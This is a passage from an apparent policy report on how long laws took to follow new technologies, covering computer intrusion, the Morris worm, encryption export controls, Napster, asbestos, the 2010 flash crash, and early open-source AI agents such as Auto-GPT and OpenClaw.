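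Existing law was a worse fit for computer intrusion, which is nearly as old. In 1962 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) printed out other people's passwords to get more time on a shared computer. Florida passed the first state law on computer crime in 1978. A federal bill failed that year and again in 1980, 1982 and 1983, according to *Nervous System*, a history column by the consultancy BRG. Some opponents said there were too few incidents to justify a law, and one witness pointed out that Florida had not yet prosecuted anyone under its law.

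In 1983 a group of adolescents known as the 414 Gang broke into a computer at a New York cancer hospital. They gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present patients and could have altered the doses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986). The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war from his bedroom, came out the same year. Congress passed a narrow law in 1984, mainly to protect government computers, state secrets and financial records. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended that law to people who damaged data or blocked others from using it. The act also criminalized trafficking in passwords, which hackers were exchanging on electronic bulletin boards.

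By the committee's figures, the United States had about 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 and nearly 5 million in 1986. That is almost ten doublings in the eight years between Florida's law and the federal Act, whereas Ogburn's industrial workforce doubled about two and a half times in fifty years. This is what the pacing problem predicts, although the number of computers is a poor guide to how many people were breaking into them. The committee agreed with a survey of businesses and public agencies that computer owners had the main responsibility for preventing computer crime, and it did not expect to rely mainly on the law.

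For years, federal prosecutors brought few computer crime cases. They indicted only one person under the 1984 law before Congress amended it, according to Mayer's *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016). He was a data processing worker who broke into federal systems at night and said he was just playing. In May 1990 the Secret Service searched premises in more than a dozen cities and seized about 40 computers, but few convictions followed. Federal charges did not rise much until the late 1990s, and they levelled off in the mid-2000s while computer crime kept growing.

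When prosecutors did use the law, it was often against people quite unlike the 414 Gang. Mayer collected charging documents from 2012 covering 133 defendants. Almost half were employees, consultants or contractors of the victim, and about half had not bypassed any technical barrier. A typical defendant had a valid password and took information they should not have. An employer can usually identify such a person, whereas an outside hacker may be anonymous or live abroad. Mayer found little reason to think the law deters skilled hackers. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma fairly well, because Congress acted early but misjudged whom the law would catch.

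### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) mentions that researchers at Xerox had experimented with worms about a decade earlier, but theirs did useful work and did not break into anything. According to the appeal ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak security was.

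The worm could break into a computer by exploiting a flaw in a mail program or in a program for looking up users, by guessing passwords, or by using a feature that let some computers connect to each other without a password.

Morris did not mean to disable the computers. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and, if so, usually left it alone. But administrators could have blocked the worm by programming their machines to report falsely that they were infected, so Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported having a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. A computer checked 70 times, for example, would have gained ten extra copies. The extra copies slowed or crashed many computers.

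Morris lost control of his worm within hours of releasing it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

Nobody counted how many computers the worm infected. Most accounts give 6,000, or a tenth of the 60,000 then on the internet, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the places it hit, still uses these numbers. GAO (1989), the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported that the figure apparently came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole internet. The worm could infect only two kinds of computer running certain versions of Unix, and there is no reason to think that MIT had a typical share of them. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the internet estimated that it had infected between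 1,000 and 3,000 computers.

The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The true cost must be above the lower figure, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time.

Programmers repaired the damage quickly, though with little coordination. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a first set of countermeasures within 12 hours, and most sites were free of the worm by the evening of Friday 4 November. Some sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the instructions for removing the worm. One warning took 26 hours to travel the three miles from Harvard to MIT, according to *Computer Security* in *Communications of the ACM*.

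GAO found that access to source code affected how fast people could respond. Berkeley gave its customers the source code, so a skilled administrator could fix a flaw without waiting for a repair. Most companies kept their source code secret, and several had reportedly not supplied repairs more than a month later.

Open code made repairs faster, but a published repair also showed intruders where the flaw was, and computers remained exposed until someone installed it. In October 1988 Berkeley had sent out a fix for a different flaw. Over the next two months, intruders used that flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore, where one supplier had not yet issued the fix, and at the Mitre Corporation, where staff had missed a machine.

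The US government responded to the worm unusually quickly too. On 14 November, 12 days after Morris released the worm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the early internet, agreed to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team in Pittsburgh. Claims Journal (2015) dates the public announcement to 6 December, though one copy of the DARPA (1988) press release is dated 13 December. The team started with five people, and more than 100 specialists agreed to help when needed.

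It could give advice but had no authority over anyone, so it was not a working regime in the sense used for aviation. Others still found it useful enough to copy. An international forum for such teams, founded in 1990, grew to represent 313 of them in 68 countries.

Prosecuting Morris took longer, partly because no federal law mentioned worms or viruses. The 1986 Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and caused at least $1,000 of loss by damaging information or preventing its use. GAO doubted that this covered every worm or virus. A virus might arrive by email, which is an authorized way to reach a computer, or it might only slow the computer down.

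A jury convicted Morris in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove that he meant to cause the loss. The Second Circuit disagreed in March 1991, holding that it was enough that he meant to get into the computers without authorization. This was the second of Bennett Moses's four problems, an uncertain application of an existing rule, and the courts settled it in a little over two years. The worm was long gone by the time Morris was sentenced, but the ruling made it clear to other programmers that they could be guilty of a crime even if a program did more harm than they intended. That is one reason people still cite the case in discussions of AI incidents.

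### Encryption: a rule that came first

The American government had rules on encryption long before encryption software spread. Until the 1970s, mainly governments used codes strong enough to resist an expert. In 1976, two researchers at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that user, and a private key, which is needed to unscramble it. Strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

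Academic research on encryption alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding it. A professional society of engineers then received a warning that its cryptography symposium would break arms export rules. The press accused the NSA of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. From 1979 the agency took a more open approach and worked out with universities when it could review their research. Vermeer thinks this agreement made the early controls effective, and that they later failed because officials did not keep companies involved as banks and online shops came to need encryption.

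US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone encrypt email with public keys. He was worried about a Senate bill that urged makers of communications equipment to make sure the government could read messages. He gave PGP away with its source code, and an acquaintance posted it to American bulletin boards and discussion groups. It was soon in use abroad. In 1992 volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped produce a much better version and released it from outside the United States.

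Customs officials began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in early 1993. He had not sent his program, PGP, abroad himself, and it was unclear whether posting a file on an American network counted as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. The investigation left him facing possible prison for three years and may have discouraged other programmers, but it had no visible effect on the spread of PGP.

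Supporters also exposed an absurdity in the export rules, which controlled source code on a disk but not in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later supporters legally exported a newer version as thousands of printed pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into a working program.

Other people challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, sued in 1995, arguing that the US Constitution protected source code as speech. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, agreed with him, and so did an appeals court in May 1999. But the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more of its judges could hear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did.

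In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. But code could still be regulated. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code was speech and still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for copying DVDs.

By then the United States had lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. Vermeer dates the turning point to 1996, when a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. American software companies were also complaining that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could, after a review, export most consumer products with encryption of any strength, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

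Vermeer concludes that export controls could not keep encryption from the people who most wanted it, but he thinks they very likely slowed its spread around the world. The controls mainly affected companies with products to sell, which commonly sold a weaker version abroad with a 40-bit key. Such a key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 a French student took only eight days to find a 40-bit key for a message sent with Netscape's web browser.

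Many websites still supported the weak versions long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and websites into using them. The controls therefore left ordinary customers with poor security, but did not stop careful criminals or foreign spies from downloading PGP for free.

Vermeer warns that governments might face similar difficulties with open-source AI models. The evidence from encryption supports the somewhat narrower claim that rules on distributing software can constrain a company that wants a licence but have little effect on a volunteer who has already published a free copy.

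### Napster and its central server

Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old student, released the music-sharing program Napster in June 1999. When someone started the program, it sent a list of the music files on their computer to Napster's servers. When a user searched the combined lists for a song, the servers sent back the addresses of users who had it. The song then went directly from one user's computer to the other's, so the servers stored no music, although users needed them to find it.

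Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, six months after its release. Judge Patel, who had earlier ruled for Bernstein, ordered the company in July 2000 to stop helping people share copyrighted songs. An appeals court suspended her order and then largely upheld it in February 2001.

Napster's lawyers relied on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that protected the makers of video recorders because the machines could be used lawfully as well as to infringe copyright. But a manufacturer of video recorders does not know what buyers do with them at home. Napster had been told about particular songs listed on its servers, and it could remove them from the list or block the users who offered them.

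Napster tried to comply by filtering out song titles, but users got around the filter by misspelling them. Judge Patel insisted on a filter that blocked every infringing song. Napster shut the service down in July 2001, about two years after its launch. Around 26 million people had used it in February of that year. They still had the program on their computers, but it didn't work without Napster's servers.

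### File sharing without a centre

A replacement already existed, because in March 2000 programmers at Nullsoft, a small company owned by AOL, had posted a program called Gnutella. AOL was about to merge with Time Warner, which owned a large record company, and had the program taken down within about a day. By then thousands of people had downloaded it. Other programmers worked out how it communicated and wrote compatible versions.

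Gnutella had no central list. Each copy of the program connected to a few others and passed search requests to them, and they passed the requests on in turn, usually for up to seven steps. If every computer has four connections and none of the paths overlap, a request reaches 4 computers, then 12 more, then 36 more, and 4,372 in total after seven steps. No single computer was essential, so a court could not shut down the network by ordering someone to switch one off. But the requests used a great deal of capacity, and searches missed anything more than seven steps away. The early network slowed badly when Napster's users began to arrive.

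Later programs reduced this problem by using some users' faster computers as temporary local indexes. Film and music companies sued two distributors of such programs, Grokster and StreamCast, in October 2001. The plaintiffs lost at first, before a trial judge in 2003 and an appeals court in 2004. Both courts found that neither distributor kept an index, could block a particular user, or could stop an infringement it learned about. The distributors' defence therefore depended on lacking the central control that Napster had.

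The Supreme Court unanimously reversed these decisions in June 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is responsible for the infringement that results. The justices cited evidence that both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users and had made no effort to develop filters. Both also earned more from advertising when people used their software more. Under this test, a company's messages and plans could matter as much as the design of its program.

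Grokster stopped distributing its program in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. The ruling made it risky to build a business on infringement, and several similar companies closed or settled over the next few years. It had much less effect on programs that nobody marketed for infringement. The programmer Bram Cohen had released BitTorrent, a method for sharing large files, in 2001. Film companies mostly left him alone and pursued websites that helped people find pirated films. When one site closed, its users could move to another and keep the same software.

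From 2003 to 2008 the music industry also took action against some 35,000 American users, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. This seemed to reduce downloading at first. In surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% within a few months in 2003, though some may only have become less willing to admit it. File sharing continued, and legal services such as Apple's music store and later Spotify probably did more to reduce piracy in the end, because they were about as convenient as the illegal programs.

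### Where control worked

| Point of control | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Morris | Convicted, but only after others had removed the worm |
| Author | Zimmermann | Three-year investigation, no charges, PGP continued to spread |
| Distributor | Sellers of encryption products | Complied, so many foreign customers had weak security |
| Distributor | AOL and Gnutella | Withdrawn within about a day, then rebuilt by others |
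| Distributor | Grokster | Business closed, but file sharing continued |
| Central server | Napster | Service ended for everyone |
| User | Phone phreaks and music sharers | A minority punished, use continued |
| The exploited weakness | Telephone network, Unix computers | Blue boxes and the worm stopped working |

Two of these methods clearly stopped the program from working. The first was to shut down a server that every copy needed, which ended Napster. But this method gives the next developer an obvious reason to do without a server. Gnutella, which had no central server, appeared while Napster was still in court.

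The other was to repair the weakness that the program exploited. AT&T did this to stop the blue box, and administrators did it to stop the Morris worm in a few days. Repair works against intrusion because the victim owns the machine and wants to fix it. PGP and Gnutella had no such victim, because people chose to install them on their own computers, which the government and the record companies had no access to.

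If an open-source AI agent depends on a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can cut the agent off, much as Napster's closure cut off its users. If people can run a good enough model on their own computers, the agent is closer to Gnutella, which had no central server to shut down.

Pressure on authors had the least direct effect. By the time authorities identified one, there were usually other copies and often other developers. Distributors were easier to influence when they were companies with money to lose. This probably explains why the Grokster ruling and the export controls changed the behaviour of businesses much more than they changed what a determined person could download.

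### Dates and lags

Each lag in the table starts at the release or first demonstration. A negative number means the law came first. For decentralized file sharing, the count starts with Gnutella.

| Case | Start | Earliest law used or aimed at it | Years to law | Later event | Years to event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue boxes | Late 1950s | Wire fraud law, 1952 | About −6 | AT&T begins to change its network, 1976 | About 18 |
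| Computer intrusion, US | 1962 | Florida's law, 1978 | 16 | First federal indictment, 1985 | 23 |
| Morris worm | November 1988 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | −2 | Conviction, January 1990 | 1.2 |
| PGP | June 1991 | Arms Export Control Act, 1976 | −15 | Investigation dropped, January 1996 | 4.6 |
| Napster | June 1999 | Copyright Act, 1976 | −23 | Service closes, July 2001 | 2.1 |
| Decentralized file sharing | March 2000 | Copyright Act, 1976 | −24 | Grokster ruling, June 2005 | 5.3 |

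In five of the six cases, a law already applied or prosecutors and courts could at least try to apply one. Computer intrusion was the only case that needed new legislation. This is good evidence for Dickinson's view that existing law can handle many new technologies, and the usual picture of legislators racing to catch up seems wrong for this kind of software. Courts took one to five years to decide how the old laws applied to the worm and to file sharing, which is quick compared with the 23 years that American pilots waited for a federal law.

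But the software still spread faster than the courts could act. Millions of people were using Napster before any judge ruled on it, and the worm had reached most of the country's main research centres by the morning after its release. A fast ruling also didn't guarantee control. The record companies won against Napster within about two years, but people were sharing music through other programs before it closed.

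## Comparisons across hazards and countries: how long from known harm to a rule

The case histories of cars, aircraft and file sharing mostly start from a first demonstration or a release. Researchers who measure from known harm report waits of five weeks to more than a century before a rule, partly because they choose different events as the start and end of the wait.

### Six hazards, many countries

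*Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) uses hand-collected data on when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seat belts.

Each delay is measured to the date the ban or obligation takes effect. Countries can be compared on a single hazard without a start date, because the evidence of harm became available to all of them at roughly the same time. A country that banned leaded petrol ten years before another was ten years faster. But this comparison doesn't show how long any country took, and it gives too much credit to countries that hardly used a product and so lost little by banning it.

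Countries banned the same hazards decades apart. Japan was the first to ban leaded petrol, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. For asbestos, the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* lists Iceland in 1983 and Norway in 1984, while EBSCO's *Asbestos ban* dates the American ban to March 2024. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* counts at least 67 countries with a ban by 2020, so more than half of the world's countries had none.

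Coad and colleagues found that a country's wealth was often a poor predictor of early bans. In 2002 Bangladesh, then one of the world's poorer countries, became the first to ban thin plastic bags, after they had blocked drains during floods. Acting early on one hazard was also a poor guide to acting early on another. Japan led the world in acting against leaded petrol, but it did not ban most asbestos until 2006, and its law against smoking in restaurants and offices took full effect only in 2020.

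So there is little sign that some governments are generally faster to regulate than others. Fink and colleagues found a similar pattern in the arrival of technologies, where the type of technology mattered more than the country.

The date of a ban can also be less definite than it looks. The notes to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Current Asbestos Bans* describe a country that still licenses imports if the alternative would cost significantly more. The Secretariat added Taiwan to its list partly because its officials had stopped issuing manufacturing permits.

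### Asbestos, from 1898 to the bans

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report from the European Environment Agency, an EU body, follows hazards from the first warning to eventual action. It measures each lag from when a competent observer first records the danger, often decades before most experts accept it. As the title suggests, the editors chose cases in which the warning was right and the response was late, so the lags are probably longer than average.

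Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. She reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs, and that a microscope showed the particles to be jagged like glass. Nobody acted on her findings, although nobody had refuted them. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry did not look into the nine deaths, and it left asbestos out of its list of causes of industrial disease.

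Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, a year after the government published its study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of the workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The figure was 66% among those with at least 20 years in the job. Both figures were probably too low, because the investigators examined only current workers and missed those who had left through illness.

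The 1931 rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the people who installed asbestos, who often breathed in more of it. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The epidemiologist Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is otherwise very rare. Britain updated its rules in 1969 but set the new dust limit without taking either cancer into account.

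| Start of the count | Years to the 1931 rules | Years to the 1969 rules | Years to the total ban of 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's warning, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 101 |
| Government study, 1930 | 1 | 39 | 69 |
| Doll's lung cancer study, 1955 | – | 14 | 44 |
| Mesothelioma study, 1960 | – | 9 | 39 |

Britain wrote its first rule very quickly if the count starts in 1930, as it could for someone who thinks a government needs a proper study before it acts. But the rule was poor, and nobody enforced it. The decades after 1960 are much harder to excuse, because the evidence was strong and Britain already had both rules and inspectors.

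Part of the delay came from how slowly asbestos diseases develop. Lung cancer from asbestos takes some 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma about 40. By the time a study could show the harm done by dust in the 1930s, factories were cleaner, and managers could say that the danger had passed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had made much the same claim in 1906, and a study presented in 1964 again suggested that the danger in the regulated parts of one factory might be over. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who were fit enough to attend the annual pensioners' party, a group that left out those who had died.

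Other governments had the same scientific evidence but acted at different times. Germany began compensating asbestos workers for lung cancer in 1943, some four decades before Britain did. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study commissioned by Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030.

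International agreements may have shortened the later part of the delay. *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban*, by Lin, Chien and colleagues, followed 99 countries from March 1989 to February 2018. The 26 that ratified both a treaty on asbestos at work and one on hazardous waste took an average of 8.9 years to ban asbestos completely, against 16.9 years for the rest. After adjusting for government effectiveness, countries with both treaties were about 42 times as likely to introduce a ban at any given moment, if they had not yet done so. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 383. Some of the difference may also arise because governments already planning a ban have little to lose by ratifying.

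Lin and colleagues count the lag from 1989, some 90 years after Deane's warning. A nine-year lag in their data may therefore be a century by the standard of *Late lessons*.

### Branwen's estimates and the crash of 2010

In notes from 2013, Branwen measured the time from when a technology became feasible to legislation or serious enforcement. Hacking took about two decades, from the discovery of the blue box to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Driverless cars took six years, from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race organized by DARPA, to 2011, when Nevada passed the first law on them. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005, but the United States had not passed a law on it when Branwen wrote.

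Branwen concluded that governments respond to new technology on the timescale of political cycles, so AI could advance for half a decade or more without meaningful political control. The evidence is a few famous cases that were not meant as a sample. The cases also have different kinds of end point. Google lobbied for Nevada's law, which required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing, so the law gave Google a clearer legal position as well as new obligations.

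The lag for high-frequency trading is much shorter if measured from a visible harm to a safeguard. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) puts the temporary loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The SEC expected the exchanges to begin as early as the next day, according to its press release (2010).

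The SEC could move this fast because it did not need a new law. American exchanges write their own rules, subject to SEC approval, and the law firm White & Case notes that they submitted these rules at the SEC's behest. Officials also had only to extend an existing safeguard to individual shares. The exchanges had introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after an earlier crash, but the SEC acknowledged that prices rarely reached the threshold. On 6 May the Dow Jones index was down 9.16% at its lowest point, just short of the 10% needed to trigger a halt.

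They also allowed for error by starting the halts as a trial due to end in December. In September the SEC extended them to more companies, and in 2012 it approved a replacement that stops trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'* (2012). A pause helps whatever the cause of a crash, so the SEC could approve the halts more than three months before regulators published their full account of the crash. Asbestos regulators had no measure they could try as easily for six months.

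The new rules did not restrict high-frequency trading itself. The European Union's much broader rules on algorithmic trading took effect in January 2018, nearly eight years after the crash. An existing agency adjusted one safeguard in five weeks, but legislating for the whole practice took years, as Branwen had expected.

### What the Governance Lag Index gets wrong

The Governance Lag Index mixes up these two kinds of response. It comes from Failure-First, a project on the safety of AI and robots. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, defines it by four dates. T_doc is when someone first documents a failure publicly, T_framework is when non-binding guidance appears, T_enact is when a law passes, and T_enforce is when an authority can enforce it:

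GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The two middle dates cancel out, so the index is T_enforce minus T_doc. The middle dates are still useful for showing how long each stage took.

Failure-First applied the index to 90 AI events from 2013 to early 2026, including self-driving car crashes and methods of tricking chatbots. The median lag was 2,032 days, or about 67 months, but this covers only the nine events that had reached enforcement. Leaving out the 81 that had not yet reached it makes the figure too low as an estimate of the typical lag.

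A more serious mistake biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Failure-First compares the 67 months with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug, and concludes that even drug regulators move faster. Its aircraft figure measures regulatory delay, the time from an application for certification to approval, when no passenger is at risk, whereas the AI figure is a governance lag. A more cautious aviation agency might take longer over each application, and the index would count this as worse governance. The conclusion about drugs also doesn't fit the numbers, since the top of the range for drugs, 84 months, is longer than 67.

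Wedd uses other comparisons, which at least start from a harm. He counts 4.5 months from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX to the model's grounding, and 82 months from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers to the enforcement of a major reform. On this evidence, AI's median lag is shorter than finance's. The 737 MAX figure measures how quickly an established agency dealt with a faulty product, but no such agency existed when people first began to die in aeroplanes.

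| What the clock measures | Start | Stop | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a new aircraft type | Application | Approval | 12–36 |
| Response to a faulty aircraft | First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | 4.5 |
| First federal law on flying in the US | First passenger death, September 1908 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 212 |
| AI, nine completed cases | Failure documented | Enforcement possible | 67 (median) |

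The closest equivalent to the AI figure is the 212 months it took for American aviation to get its first federal law, and by that measure AI governance has been about three times as fast. This comparison is also rough, because it sets a single history against a median of nine quite different events. But it is enough to reverse the index's conclusion, so anyone comparing lags should first check that they all run between the same kinds of events.

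The fastest of the nine AI cases is more informative than the median. A recall involving the American road safety agency came 65 days after a near miss between a Waymo self-driving car and a school bus. Failure-First attributes the speed to an identifiable incident, press attention and a regulator that already had authority over the product. The SEC had much the same advantages in 2010.

### What goes with a quick response

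The visibility of a harm seems to matter a great deal to how soon a rule follows. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the burdens of innovation as often "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". That description fits asbestos well but hardly fits the flash crash. Journalists can make an old harm visible, though. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. By 1984 the government had introduced licensing and stricter exposure limits. The medical evidence had barely changed, and the main study linking asbestos to the disease was already 22 years old when the documentary aired.

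An existing agency helps only if it uses its powers. Britain's factory inspectors discovered the asbestos problem themselves and had rules to enforce from 1931, but did very little for almost forty years. The SEC, by contrast, regulated a few exchanges that also wanted investors to regain confidence.

Substitutes make a ban cheaper but don't guarantee one. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. According to Gee and Greenberg, asbestos producers formed cartels that held back substitutes, and asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused. The US government banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the industry sued, and an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991.

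Leaded petrol is the best case for judging how much organized opposition matters, because a powerful industry's interests changed while the hazard stayed the same. Scientists warned about lead in petrol between 1922 and 1925, but the phase-down described by the European Environment Agency ran from 1977 to 1995. Companies that sold lead additives denied the danger throughout. In 1995 one manufacturer, Associated Octel, called lead "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt", an argument recorded by the Oxford Lead Symposium.

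In the 1970s carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so the car industry now needed unleaded petrol, regardless of the health evidence. Research on lead poisoning was growing in the same years, so the converter was only part of the reason leaded petrol was phased out, but it gave regulators the support of a powerful industry and made refiners produce unleaded petrol in quantity. Countries that acted later could buy fuel that was already being made. According to Our World in Data, nearly every country in Sub-Saharan Africa still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it, and all of them had banned it by 2006.

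## Open-source agents observed: from Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Open-source AI agents are too new for anyone to have studied their effects over decades, as doctors eventually did with asbestos. The first famous one, Auto-GPT, appeared in March 2023, and OpenClaw was only a year old in November 2026. Because the developers work in public, there is an unusually complete record of what they built, but a much poorer one of who uses the agents.

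### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it relied on. A user gave the program a role and up to five goals. The program sent these to GPT-4 and requested a plan, a criticism of the plan and a next command, such as searching the web or writing a file. It carried out the command, sent the result back to GPT-4 and requested another command. The user could approve every step or let the program run unattended.

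Within about a month of its release, Auto-GPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code. It showed that a fairly short program could turn a model that only wrote text into an agent, but also that such an agent could do little at the time. When one user gave it the goal of destroying humanity, it only looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

People with more ordinary goals were often disappointed too. Auto-GPT repeated searches it had already done and lost track of its task, partly because GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It was also expensive, because GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written. A step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 cost 24 cents, so a task of 50 such steps cost $12, even if it failed.

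Agents usually failed at long tasks because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability p^n. For 50 steps, that is about 8% if p is 0.95, 61% if p is 0.99 and 95% if p is 0.999. A small improvement in the model can therefore make an unreliable agent useful.

Interest in Auto-GPT had faded by the summer of 2023, and its developers later turned it into a platform for building automated workflows. Over the next two years, AI companies trained their models to use tools and to notice and correct their own mistakes. Models also became able to take in far more text at once, and developers agreed on common ways of connecting them to other software. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes.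 For the leading models of late 2025, the estimated task length was between two and five hours.

### Five names in ten weeks

OpenClaw began as a way to use AI through WhatsApp. The earliest entry Willison (2026) found in its code history is from 24 November 2025, when Peter Steinberger was calling the project Warelay, for "WhatsApp Relay". Steinberger renamed it Clawdis on 3 December and Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. Binns (2026) describes it as a "weekend project" by a single developer.

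OpenClaw became famous in late January as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger to reconsider the name, and he changed it to Moltbot on 27 January after a 5am discussion with users. Three days later, after a trademark search, he changed it to OpenClaw. Steinberger wrote in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the project had passed 100,000 GitHub stars and that its site had drawn two million visitors in one week.

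According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the free project, and Mark Zuckerberg had contacted him personally about working with Meta. On 15 February, less than three weeks after the change to Moltbot, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent.

Volunteers kept the project going in the meantime. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes them trying to keep up with the demands of a new kind of product without losing the experimental spirit that created it. The foundation opened in July 2026 with a full-time team and corporate sponsors. The software company Red Hat announced its sponsorship on 9 September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026).

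### How OpenClaw works

An OpenClaw user needs a computer that stays on, a chat app and access to an AI model. The OpenClaw program runs on the computer and connects the chat app to the model. Most users also install skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task.

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants a message on Telegram whenever the school emails about something important. The parent types this request in the chat app. The program adds background information and sends it all to the model, which returns an instruction to read the inbox. The program does so and sends the emails to the model. If one mentions homework due tomorrow, the model returns an instruction to message the parent. The program can also contact the model on a schedule, so the parent only has to ask once.

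The background information comes from plain text files on the user's computer. They contain rules for the agent, facts about the user and notes from earlier sessions, and the model needs them because it has no memory of earlier sessions. Another file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The standard version opens with the statement that the model is not a chatbot and is becoming someone, according to *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anyone can read and edit these files, and they still work if the user switches to another model.

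A skill is also mostly text. It might explain in ordinary English how to book a table or publish a web page, with little or no code. What the agent can do depends on the computer it runs on, so the same skill may be harmless on one machine and have access to everything on another.

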